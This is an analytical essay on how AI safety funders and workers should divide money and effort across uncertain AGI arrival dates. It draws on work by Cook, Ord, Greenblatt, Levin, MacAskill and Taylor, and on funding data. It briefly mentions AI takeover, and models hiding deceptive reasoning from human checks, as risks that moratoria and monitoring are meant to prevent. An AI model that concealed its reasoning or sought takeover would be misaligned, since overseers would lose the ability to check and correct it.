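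Research and influence build up as stocks, with diminishing returns to each year's spending. In Cook's estimates, doubling the research budget in a given year produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Both stocks also decay. Half of any influence is gone in about three years, because the developers it was gained over lose ground to others, while research goes out of date more slowly. Together the two stocks make up "preparedness". The probability that AGI goes well, *Q*, rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

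∫ *p*(*t*) · *Q*(*t*) · e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*. The last term discounts later years, at 2% a year, for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. In words, the funder is maximising the chance that AGI goes well, averaged over all the dates on which it might come.

Cook and Corlouer solved this for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. These are the approximate shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030:

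| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The community was spending at most 3% a year at the time, below every figure in the table. In every case, funders should spend faster if the expected date is earlier, and the difference is largest when the problem is hard. A funder with a hard problem and decades to go does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but a median date of 2030 leaves no time to do this.

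The S-shaped curve also lets the model represent cases where the first units of work achieve almost nothing, whereas a logarithm always makes them the most valuable. Somebody who thinks, as Mowshowitz does, that no existing plan would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well could conclude that money is better saved for worlds with more time. Cook and Corlouer tested this and found that saving was only occasionally the best policy for a funder who expected AGI soon. It required a low chance of success now, steep gains within reach over the next few decades, and influence that either mattered little or stayed affordable. They also found cases in which a funder whose median date for AGI was 2050 should spend heavily immediately, because influence was essential and would soon decay or become expensive.

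Their inputs are now out of date. Their middle case used a median AGI arrival year of 2040, which matched the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, in October 2022. They put the money available at about $4 billion, based on a total for effective altruism that was more than half Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth. His company FTX collapsed in November 2022. In their model, a funder with less money spends a smaller share of it each year, so the loss is a reason to spend more slowly.

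Changes in the forecasts also favor faster spending, and probably have the larger effect. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Nikola Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Not everyone has moved so far. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, with a median of 2040 for full automation.

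The earliest median date for AGI that Cook and Corlouer considered was eight years away when they wrote, while Jurkovic's is little more than one year away. A funder who agreed with him would have to extrapolate well beyond their results, presumably to more than 35% a year, while one who agreed with Erdil would still be somewhere near their middle column. The model also assumes that money cannot delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer thought this would matter little for early dates, since a funder could do little to change them. But Jurkovic thinks the best thing most people in AI safety can do is campaign for a slowdown or pause. If he is right, the model leaves out the most valuable use of the funder's money.

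Cook's model has around 40 inputs, and he says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, but the direction of the result is easier to believe, because a funder with less time before the deadline has less time for its investments to grow.

### Expected value or least regret

Like Cotton-Barratt, Cook and Corlouer, Ord multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and looks for the highest total. The 80,000 Hours summary of his interview lists 14 common mistakes about timelines, including choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one with the most impact. The author may feel like a "chump" if AI overtakes her book, but in Ord's view that does not make her decision wrong.

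Minimising regret is also a formal rule, with serious defenders, and it can recommend something quite different. The regret of a plan, in a given outcome, is how much worse it does than the best plan for that outcome. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a funder can pay for quick projects, long projects or a mixture, with these invented payoffs:

| Plan | AI comes early (20%) | AI comes late (80%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
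|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quick projects | 60 | 15 | 24 | 30 |
| All long projects | 0 | 45 | 36 | 60 |
| Two-thirds quick, one-third long | 40 | 25 | 28 | 20 |

Putting the whole budget into long projects gives the highest expected value. But if AI comes early, that plan achieves nothing where quick projects would have achieved 60, a larger regret than any other plan risks. The mixture limits the largest possible regret to 20, the lowest any split can achieve. A funder who follows the regret rule would spend two-thirds of her budget on quick projects, even though AI is less likely to come early than late.

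The result resembles Ord's hedge, but the reason for it is different. Each extra unit in the table is as useful as the one before, so diminishing returns can't justify spreading the money. The rule also ignores the probabilities. If early arrival had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the funder would still have to spend two-thirds of her budget on it. This gives Ord a strong reason to reject the rule, since his whole case depends on early arrival being credible, and the rule would have her prepare just as much for a date that nobody takes seriously.

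Ignoring the probabilities looks more sensible to someone who doesn't trust them. Analysts call it "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on the odds, or even on how an action would lead to a result. Some analysts prefer robust plans, which turn out acceptably under a wide range of assumptions even if they are not the best under any. If the funder needs at least 20 in either outcome, only the mixture meets that requirement. Choosing it lowers her expected value by 8 points if the 20% estimate is correct, but she no longer has to worry much about whether it is. If the true chance were 50%, funding only long projects would yield an average of just 22.5, compared with 32.5 for the mixture.

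AI timelines fit the description of deep uncertainty fairly well, and Ord himself insists that "we don't know". He can reply that a planner who refuses to use probabilities must still choose which assumptions to guard against, which amounts to judging some of them too unlikely to matter. He could also build his doubts about the 20% into the calculation. Cook did something similar in an addition to the spending model, replacing nearly all of his single guesses with ranges and looking for the schedule that did best on average over random draws. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook called these schedules robust, but they still maximise an expected value, over more kinds of uncertainty. He also ran few samples and regarded the results as preliminary.

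For a government or a large funder, the choice of rule matters less than the table suggests. When returns diminish, each project aimed at one date makes the next project for that date less valuable, so maximising expected value already spreads effort across dates. The two rules lead to different decisions about dates that a planner considers very unlikely. In the worked example, a planner who maximises expected value stops preparing for early arrival once its probability falls below 4.8%. One who wants a robust plan, and suspects that her estimate of 4% should really be 15%, would keep some preparation going.

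## The case for doing more than hedging

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Ord that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, but he argued in a forum reply to the essay that most people should still focus on early arrival. His reply was the most upvoted on several forums, and Wiblin raised it with Ord in the 80,000 Hours interview. By "most people" Greenblatt meant most of the available talent, with better workers counting for more, so he left room for some long projects. He gave three reasons for focusing on early arrival.

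One argument for doing more than hedging is that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage. Ord had already granted that fewer people work on the problem now than probably will later. Greenblatt added that early arrival is easier to target, because less will have changed by then. He also thinks early arrival is riskier, and that most kinds of work do more good where the risk is higher, though he warned that this depends on his own views about the risk. (There must be a limit to this, because if early arrival were almost certain to end badly, extra work would achieve as little as if it were almost certain to go well.) Finally, people think more concretely about things that are close, and he expects this to protect them from some biases. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and a co-author, questions the claim about leverage.

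Greenblatt also thinks early arrival is fairly likely. In March he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Ord gives 10% within three years and 20% within five, but for transformative AI, which could come some time after full automation, so the two disagree less than a direct comparison of these figures would imply. Even a small difference can matter. In the worked example with logarithmic returns, raising the chance of early arrival from 20% to 25% increases the amount the planner allocates to it from 64 units to 85. Greenblatt said that he states probabilities close to his own view, before adjusting for other people's opinions, so that experts don't end up copying one another. When he does adjust, his distribution gets a bit wider and its median later, but his probability of very early arrival rises.

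His last reason is that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful, and seldom does much harm, if transformative AI comes later. Work aimed at later arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. For example, a method for monitoring today's AI agents might still help in 2035, but a training programme whose first students graduate in 2031 cannot help in 2028.

Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that fewer people should focus on early arrival because of the value of work on "better futures", meaning how good the future will be if humanity avoids catastrophe. Some people want much more of this work. Their view would support the counterargument if a large share of effort should go to this work and if it is more effective when AI arrives later. Greenblatt doesn't currently accept either condition, but he is very unsure about both.

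### Weighting dates by the decisions people make

Greenblatt didn't say in the reply how much more leverage early work has. Trevor Levin estimated it in *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post on Multiplier, the newsletter of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He argues that people will make important decisions both before and after transformative AI arrives, and have probably made some already, so its arrival shouldn't be treated as a deadline after which nothing counts. If humanity gets through the most dangerous period, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve or expand civilisation. Levin therefore estimates the share of important decisions that will fall in each period and multiplies it by the leverage of work aimed at that period.

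| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The shares of importance come from a conversation in which Greenblatt endorsed roughly those figures. On their own, they favour patience, since a project that pays off only after 2028 would lose just 15% of its value. The leverage multipliers reverse this conclusion, but they are the weakest part of the calculation. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving. He wrote that they were quite possibly "totally wrong", although he thought the arguments for larger ratios were about as good as the arguments for smaller ones. If the first multiplier were 1 instead of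 3, the years before 2029 would get about 20% of the weight, and if it were 10, they would get 72%.

Levin gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her record would matter more. If she plans around a median arrival date at the end of 2033, five years at 1.4 times the impact equal seven years of ordinary work, so the options tie. If she uses the shares of importance, she loses the 15 points that fall before 2029 and gains 18, which is 40% of the 45 points that fall between 2029 and 2036, so she should take the degree. Once she includes leverage, she loses 44 points and gains only about 17. The degree would have to double her effectiveness to break even.

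Levin compares this to a fire, where it is better to turn up immediately with a weaker hose. But he doesn't say nobody should take a master's, and he isn't sure that AI safety specialists divide their effort very differently from what his numbers imply. He also regards a degree as a fairly flexible investment, because it is still useful if nothing decisive happens before 2029. He is more doubtful about research aimed specifically at late arrival, since the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like by then.

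### How good a long project has to be

On Levin's weights, a project that produces results only after 2028 keeps 56% of its value, so it must be about 1.8 times as good as a quick project. One that produces results only after 2036 keeps 13% and must be nearly 8 times as good. These requirements are much stricter than Ord's. If the weight is spread evenly within each of Levin's four-year periods, a five-year book started in January 2027 loses about 62% of its value, compared with Ord's 20%. It must therefore be 2.6 times as good as a quick project, instead of 1.25 times.

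These thresholds assume that the quick project stays fully useful in all the later periods. Greenblatt expects early work to transfer well, but some of it will surely go out of date. The less of it that transfers, the easier it is for a long project to win:

| Usefulness the quick project keeps after 2028 | How many times better a project must be if it pays off only after 2028 | The same, if it pays off only after 2036 |
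|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Half | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| None | 0.8 | 3.4 |

If the quick project is useless after 2028, a long project that pays off from 2029 can be somewhat worse and still be the right choice. So whether early work remains useful later matters about as much as its leverage, and neither Greenblatt nor Levin offers data on whether it does.

Ord sees a tenfold advantage in some long projects over quick ones. After a wait until 2029, the long project would still be worth 5.6 times as much as the quick one. If the wait lasts until 2037, that falls to 1.3 times, too small a margin to trust given how rough these estimates are. A project with a hundredfold advantage, which the published summary of the interview also mentions, would still be worth about 13 times as much in 2037.

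Most choices are less lopsided than that. A project five times as good as the quick alternative should go ahead if it pays off in 2029, but not if it pays off only after 2036 and the quick alternative keeps at least half its usefulness.

Ord's examples of very large multiples also took a long time. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, he had to ask what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". It is now a field at many universities, and governments compete for the people who entered it early. A field founded in 2027 that took as long to mature would have most of its effect in the period that Levin gives 13% of the weight. But some benefits can come sooner. Five years after Ord first thought of Giving What We Can, dozens of people were working together on it and related projects.

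### Ord's reply

Ord agreed with nearly all of Greenblatt's points when Wiblin read them to him. He told 80,000 Hours that he had perhaps focused too much on the haircut and not enough on the other advantages of early work. He also accepted the point about concreteness, since a safety researcher planning for a distant date may be more likely to drift into unproductive theory. But he said Greenblatt's reasons "don't apply to everyone".

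One of his counterexamples was the person with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035. She would have plenty of concrete short-term goals along the way, so she is less likely to drift than the theorist. About 23% of Levin's weight falls from 2035 onwards, and she has only a 50% chance of getting the post. If nothing she did before then mattered, the post would have to be roughly nine times as valuable as her best immediate option to justify aiming for it. That seems possible for someone who would be writing a country's AI policy and could otherwise get only a junior job, but much less likely for someone who is already a strong safety researcher.

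Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ord expects about half of long plans to be replaced by something quicker. Greenblatt says most people should focus on early arrival, and Ord's counterexamples, people with unusually good long-term opportunities, could fall in the remaining minority. Greenblatt also isn't betting on early arrival in Ord's sense, because he doesn't treat it as certain.

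The difference matters more to a funder with a large budget. A funder who accepts Levin's numbers would put 44% of the weight on the years before 2029, while Ord gives those years a probability of only about 10%. She would still have good reason to fund some long projects but would turn down many that pass Ord's test.

### Changing the date

Greenblatt and Levin ask how to divide effort between dates, and Ord describes preparation as a race against an unknown date. None of these framings draws attention to the possibility of postponing the date. The reader who told Ord that specialists do too little to delay transformative AI thought a pause was the best answer if AI would otherwise come soon. The reader also leaned towards a pause if AI was further off, but less confidently, because some research might do more good when there is plenty of time for it.

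Delay can also be a hedge, because it makes early arrival, the case for which the world is least prepared, less likely. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and AI would go well 50% of the time if it came early and 80% of the time if it came late. A campaign with a 5% chance of turning early arrival into late arrival would raise the overall chance of success by 0.3 percentage points (20% × 5% × 30 points). To do as much good, a safety project would have to raise the chance of success in the early case from 50% to 51.5%. If that chance were only 20% to begin with, the project would have to raise it to 23% to match the campaign. In this invented example, delay is worth more the less prepared people would be for early arrival. Anyone who accepts Ord's reason for hedging therefore has a reason to consider delay.

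Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks delay has another advantage. Elmore (2025) argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that a pause depends less than other proposals on when transformative AI arrives, so campaigners can ignore most changes in the forecasts. This is true of the decision to campaign, but less clearly true of when a pause should begin, because one that starts too early could use up public support before the dangerous systems exist.

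Governments could avoid part of that problem by preparing for a halt before deciding whether to order one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. For instance, governments would need to know where the specialised chips are and be able to check how people use them. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. They want a halt eventually, possibly for decades, but they think even people who doubt that it will be necessary should want governments to be able to order one. The Off Switch would be like the evacuation plan in the volcano example.

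Building an Off Switch would be expensive and slow. Barnett and Scher admit that it would be difficult to implement, that a halt would slow down the benefits of AI, and that it isn't a complete strategy. They rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low under a halt, but the risk of locking in a harmful political order as medium. These ratings are their own judgement, and a reader who thinks alignment is easier than they do would see less reason to accept these drawbacks.

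*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort to hold back AI capabilities but rejects the view that the safety community should more or less abandon technical research to do so. It argues that even if alignment is difficult, learning how to make AI safe is still well worth the effort, especially learning to make AI systems that can safely do alignment research themselves. The two kinds of work also support each other, because a delay is more useful if researchers have something to do with the extra time, and it makes a long research project more likely to finish before AI arrives.

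### Ord's moratorium

Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a pause. To him, a pause means that development starts again when the time runs out, which implies that everybody agrees on the goal and only wants to reach it a little later. A moratorium lasts until people decide to lift it. He compares this to a parent deciding that the family won't go skydiving. The children might persuade her later with good evidence, but she doesn't have to name a date when they will go.

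Ord and Wiblin disagreed about the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Wiblin didn't sign it. He now thinks the pause would have achieved almost nothing, because the supply of computing power would have kept growing and the models were neither dangerous enough to be worth stopping nor capable enough to help with safety research. Ord signed it on the principle that people should plan for such a momentous technology as carefully as its importance demands. At the time, AI companies' alignment teams had roughly ten people each. He pointed out that even a 1% risk of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

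He has also signed a more recent call for a moratorium on superintelligence, partly because he thinks it would be wrong for companies to create something more powerful than humanity against the wishes of most people alive. He would like at least half the people on Earth to think it a good idea first. He has no complete list of conditions for lifting the moratorium, but suggests applying the ordinary standards of evidence for anyone who wants to impose a large risk on strangers.

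Ord doesn't know exactly where to draw the line, but he suggested several possibilities to 80,000 Hours. Governments could forbid AI above a certain level of capability, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a year. They could also cap the amount of AI work that companies use to improve AI. Such a cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but inspectors could check it fairly easily, at least in Western laboratories. A general ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder to enforce, because companies already use AI to write much of their code and many cases would be borderline. A panel of judges could decide disputed cases.

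The United States and China would also need to verify each other's compliance with an agreement. Ord thinks people give up on this too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. He recalls that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce each other's bomber fleets, someone thought of sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Similarly, each country could bring a million advanced AI chips to Geneva, let the other test them, and then destroy them or hand them to an international body for humanitarian use. This would work even if neither side knew how many chips the other had. But it would only prove that those chips were gone, so it couldn't enforce a complete moratorium by itself.

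### How a moratorium could backfire

Wiblin raised several ways a moratorium could make things worse, and Ord accepted that they were possible. If it came too early, people might see it as a panic over nothing. Governments would then lift it, and campaigners would find it harder to get another when the danger was real. Ord thinks it is at least as likely that people would get used to a moratorium, and that investors who had expected enormous profits from unrestricted AI would write off their losses and stop pushing for it to end.

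Wiblin also worried about what would happen during a moratorium. Factories would go on making chips, so companies could train much larger models as soon as governments lifted the restrictions, and progress might then be faster than if there had been no moratorium. Companies that were behind would also catch up with the leaders at the permitted limit, so more of them would be ready to race when the moratorium ended, and each would have a stronger reason to rush. Ord's answer to the build-up of chips is to extend the restrictions to the machines that make them. Only ASML supplies the most advanced of these machines, so governments might not have to restrict any other company. He had no comparable answer to the problem of companies catching up, which would be especially serious if people expected the moratorium to end soon.

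Both risks make timing important. Wiblin thought the case for a moratorium was stronger for 2027 than for 2023, and might be stronger still for 2028. Ord replied that by 2028 it might be too late. Nobody can identify the best moment in advance, and governments could easily take a year to act after people start calling for a moratorium, so campaigners have to begin before they think the time is right.

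A narrower agreement might be possible sooner. Current AI models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so people can check it for signs of deception. Wiblin suggested that companies agree not to develop methods that would make this reasoning unreadable, which he thought was plausible within a year. As far as he knew, no company had gone far in that direction, so none would have to give up much. Ord liked the idea and suggested that each company promise not to be the first to develop such methods. He warned that it might be hard to tell whether a rival had broken the promise, and Wiblin proposed rules to protect whistleblowers.

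## The case for giving more weight to later arrival

Greenblatt argues that people can remove more risk if AI comes early. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor accept part of this but think it answers only half of the question. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the surviving civilisation flourishes, and its chance of flourishing may also depend on when AI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor tried to estimate how much in a research note that Forethought published in January 2026. They did not consider how likely each date is, so their results concern only leverage.

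### Three dates

MacAskill and Taylor compare three worlds, in which full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds it first. Progress comes mostly from better software, so it is fast, and one company or government could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Most governments and industries have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreement exists. People in AI safety are rich because many of them own shares in AI companies, but they don't have time to spend most of the money well.

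By 2035, the world will have had about a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as early 2026 systems. An American project will probably still lead, though China has a substantial chance of leading instead. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

MacAskill and Taylor expect that the later automation comes, the slower progress will be afterward. If each improvement in AI is hard and expensive to make, automation will arrive late and will also speed up progress less. Slower progress gives institutions more warning of each problem and more time to solve it with the help of AI that people can still control.

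The value of a project depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if it arrives in 2027. Supporting a candidate for a state legislature makes more sense if it arrives in 2035 or 2045, when she might hold national office. Helping to build a community of AI safety researchers in China also makes more sense for later arrival, because it would take years and would matter more if China were leading in AI.

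### What the future is worth

People can improve the long-term future by making an AI takeover less likely, or by making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. MacAskill and Taylor add the two effects together:

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) · *K*₀ + *P*₁ · (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P* is the chance of avoiding takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale from 0 (the value after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after somebody's work. Safety research raises *P*, so it is worth more when *K* is high, and work to prevent coups raises *K*, so it is worth more when *P* is high.

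To estimate *K*, they assume that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that humanity has to clear four hurdles to reach one. Each author guessed the chance of clearing each hurdle, given that humanity had cleared the earlier ones, and multiplied the four probabilities.

| Chance of clearing the hurdle (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
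| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
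| **Product (*K*)** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about people's values, but only the ratios between dates matter here, and their ratios are similar. Both think the future is worth most if automation comes in 2035, at 30–50% more than if it comes in 2027 and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. The top of the second range comes from an arithmetic error. Taylor's published product for 2045 is 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to about 0.16, which makes the 2035 future worth about 75% more instead of 93%.

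These ratios give a break-even rule for anyone trying to prevent takeover. If a researcher could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case, she would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case for her work to have equal leverage. To choose between the dates, she must also consider how likely each one is. If she thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035, her work would have to cut the risk by 2.6 to 3 points in the 2027 case to break even.

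The correction is small compared with some estimates of the leverage of early work. Levin gave the years before 2029 a multiplier of 3. Dividing that by 1.3 to 1.5 leaves 2 to 2.3, which lowers the weight on those years in his calculation from 44% to roughly 35%, still more than any other period gets. This assumes that his multiplier didn't already allow for the value of the future.

MacAskill and Taylor don't ask anyone to rely on their numbers, and Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses". Both first expected the future to be worth more the later AI arrived, because early arrival looked so chaotic, but they changed their minds while filling in the table. They write that they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had done the exercise on another day. Their agreement is also weak evidence, since they worked on the estimates together.

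The rule also depends on what a person values. Someone who thinks all futures without a takeover or other catastrophe are about equally good can ignore every row except the one about catastrophes. Taylor's figures in that row fall only from 97% to 95%, so early work would need no extra advantage. The 30–50% premium comes from MacAskill and Taylor's view that humanity could survive and still fall far short of a near-best future.

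For work that improves the future once people have avoided takeover, they give more weight to arrival dates ten or more years away. They expect takeover to be less likely by then, because more people will have worked on preventing it and slower progress will leave more time to react. In an invented example, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in 2027 and 80% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth a third more in 2045. But they are unsure whether people could achieve the same improvement later. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably have much less influence over a government or Chinese project.

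### How much depends on China

One reader of the note was startled by its claim that authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future if AI came later. The reader could not see why the United States would lose its lead, and thought the note had barely explained a major premise. MacAskill and Taylor do give some reasons. A later arrival gives Chinese companies more time to catch up and China more time to make its own advanced chips. A later acceleration is also more likely to depend on building chips quickly, and China may be better at expanding industrial production. These reasons support expecting some shift, but they don't justify the even odds that the note assumes for 2045.

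Taylor's estimates for the first hurdle illustrate the assumption. She gives China a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage at the three dates, and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time, which adds 5, 15 and 25 percentage points of risk. She gives the United States an 85%, 55% or 35% chance of such an advantage, and puts the risk of a coup in that case at 22%, 10% or 7%, which adds about 19, 6 and 2 points. The main source of risk therefore shifts from an American coup in 2027 to China in 2045.

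Suppose instead that a dominant China would be no more prone to extreme concentration of power than a dominant United States. With Taylor's other figures unchanged, the 2035 future would be worth about 44% more than the 2027 future, up from 31%. The objection about China therefore strengthens the case against focusing on 2027. It weakens the case for 2035 over 2045, reducing the advantage of 2035 from 75% to 60%. Taylor's low figures for 2045 on values and reflection also partly reflect the prospect of Chinese dominance. If those rose to their 2035 levels too, the 2045 future would be worth slightly more than the 2035 future.

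People also disagree about whether Chinese dominance would be worse. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) argues that it would, but on narrower grounds than many critics of China use. According to the post, the average person might live fairly well, and a government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech. The greater loss would be moral progress, which would probably come more readily from a liberal society. A commenter replied that Western government might not survive advanced AI, and that they might slightly prefer a future led by China. They worried in particular about Western belief in eternal punishment. Another participant cited a survey of more than 1,000 people in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Nobody in the exchange had much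 evidence about how either country would behave after gaining that much power.

### A different world by 2035

Ord's reasons for taking late arrival seriously concern how much the world could change first, so they don't require estimating the value of the future. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, he expects the main features of the world to be familiar, including the American president and the leading companies. If it arrives in 2035, two presidential elections will have passed. Large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote, and AI technology could change as much in another nine. A financial bubble might also have burst and ruined the companies that are now ahead.

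The balance between countries could also shift. Ord thinks American export controls on chips could backfire by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and, by 2035, 13 years to do it. By then, China might also have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips. Unemployment above 10% could make voters demand regulation that no politician would propose today. People who had warned about AI for years might have lost influence because the transformation they talked about had not come.

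For this reason, Ord advises people to be more open to plans that could not work at present, and less keen on plans that depend on who currently runs a company or ministry. He thinks they should be slower to compromise their values to please those leaders, and should avoid predictions that would discredit them if transformative AI took another decade to arrive. He adds that they can spend less time on the daily AI news.

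Some of this advice conflicts with preparing for early arrival. An official drafting an emergency plan for 2027 needs to know who runs which company. But a large organisation can give that job to one group and have another work on plans that would survive a change of government.

Late arrival also gives projects time to compound, as Giving What We Can did over 17 years and the field of AI governance over about ten. If an organisation's impact grew by 50% a year, it would be 3.4 times its original size after three years and 38 times after nine. After three years, the organisation might well look worse than a quick research project. Few organisations grow that steadily, but the example shows why Ord's haircut, which accounts only for the chance of being too late, isn't enough to decide whether to start one.

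One forum commenter objected to working on late arrival now, arguing that if AI comes late, people lose little by doing that work later, whereas work aimed at early arrival has to happen now. This is persuasive for a research paper that somebody could write equally well in 2030, but not for work that compounds. Founding a field in 2031 rather than 2027 cuts the time it has to grow before 2035 from eight years to four.

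### People and money

MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to people who do the work and people who fund it. They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject can beat the break-even rule on the early date. These people can start immediately, and few others can, so they should focus on early arrival.

Large sums of money are harder to use at short notice. If automation comes by 2027, funders still have to find projects and train staff, and MacAskill and Taylor doubt that tens of billions of dollars could do much good in that time. If it comes nearer 2035, funders can expand gradually. They may also get a period in which AI can do the work of a human researcher while people still control it. They could then pay for as many equally skilled copies as they liked, without recruiting anyone.

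This is in tension with Ord's advice to hedge. If a funder's money has less leverage on early arrival, she should give early arrival a smaller share of her budget than its probability. She could still accept that the world should hedge, because that hedge would consist mostly of people's time rather than money. Her first grants would go to experienced teams that can use money immediately, and the rest of her budget would go to projects for later dates.

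A funder can spend money soon and still be preparing for a later arrival date. A grant she makes this month may found an institute that does its best work in 2035. MacAskill and Taylor's argument is therefore compatible with fast spending, as long as much of the money goes to work that needs time to grow.

### How fast funders have moved

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has sharply increased its commitments. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had already urged other funders to join it in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which called this a uniquely high-impact moment for new donors.

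Other funders are mostly growing too, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which gives these estimates for the five largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |

The combined total for 2026 is a little over three times that for 2025, but the figures are rough. Longview's estimate for 2026 is double what it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The bulletin's count of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants also differs from the funder's own.

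Growth like this is some evidence that money can be spent quickly. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute meant to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first talking to its founder. It also gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment organisation. But a commitment only shows that a funder found somewhere to send the money, and it will take years to find out how much good a grant of that size did.

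Coefficient Giving's staff also describe the shortage that MacAskill and Taylor predicted. In May 2026 they wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in her first year, and that if they hired one fewer, the money would usually go unspent for another year. When a puzzled commenter named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, the reply was that some wanted a wider range of donors, some could spend the money usefully but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, and others were waiting for somebody to have time to assess them. This suggests that funders could give out more money quickly if they accepted lower expected returns.

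Coefficient Giving is hurrying only partly because transformative AI may arrive early. Its head of grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if it arrives late. New donors may soon bring far more money, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. One team works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while the others prepare for a range of arrival dates. This is close to the portfolio Ord recommends.

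### Saving for later

MacAskill has since gone further than the January note. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation, he and Tom Davidson discussed the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. A donor who invests until then could plausibly multiply her money by 10 to 100, and could then hire AI workers instead of competing for scarce people. They also discussed the risks that other new money might crowd hers out, that her values might drift while she waited, and that good philanthropy might depend on real-world lessons that more AI labour couldn't speed up. They thought the case was much weaker for small donors.

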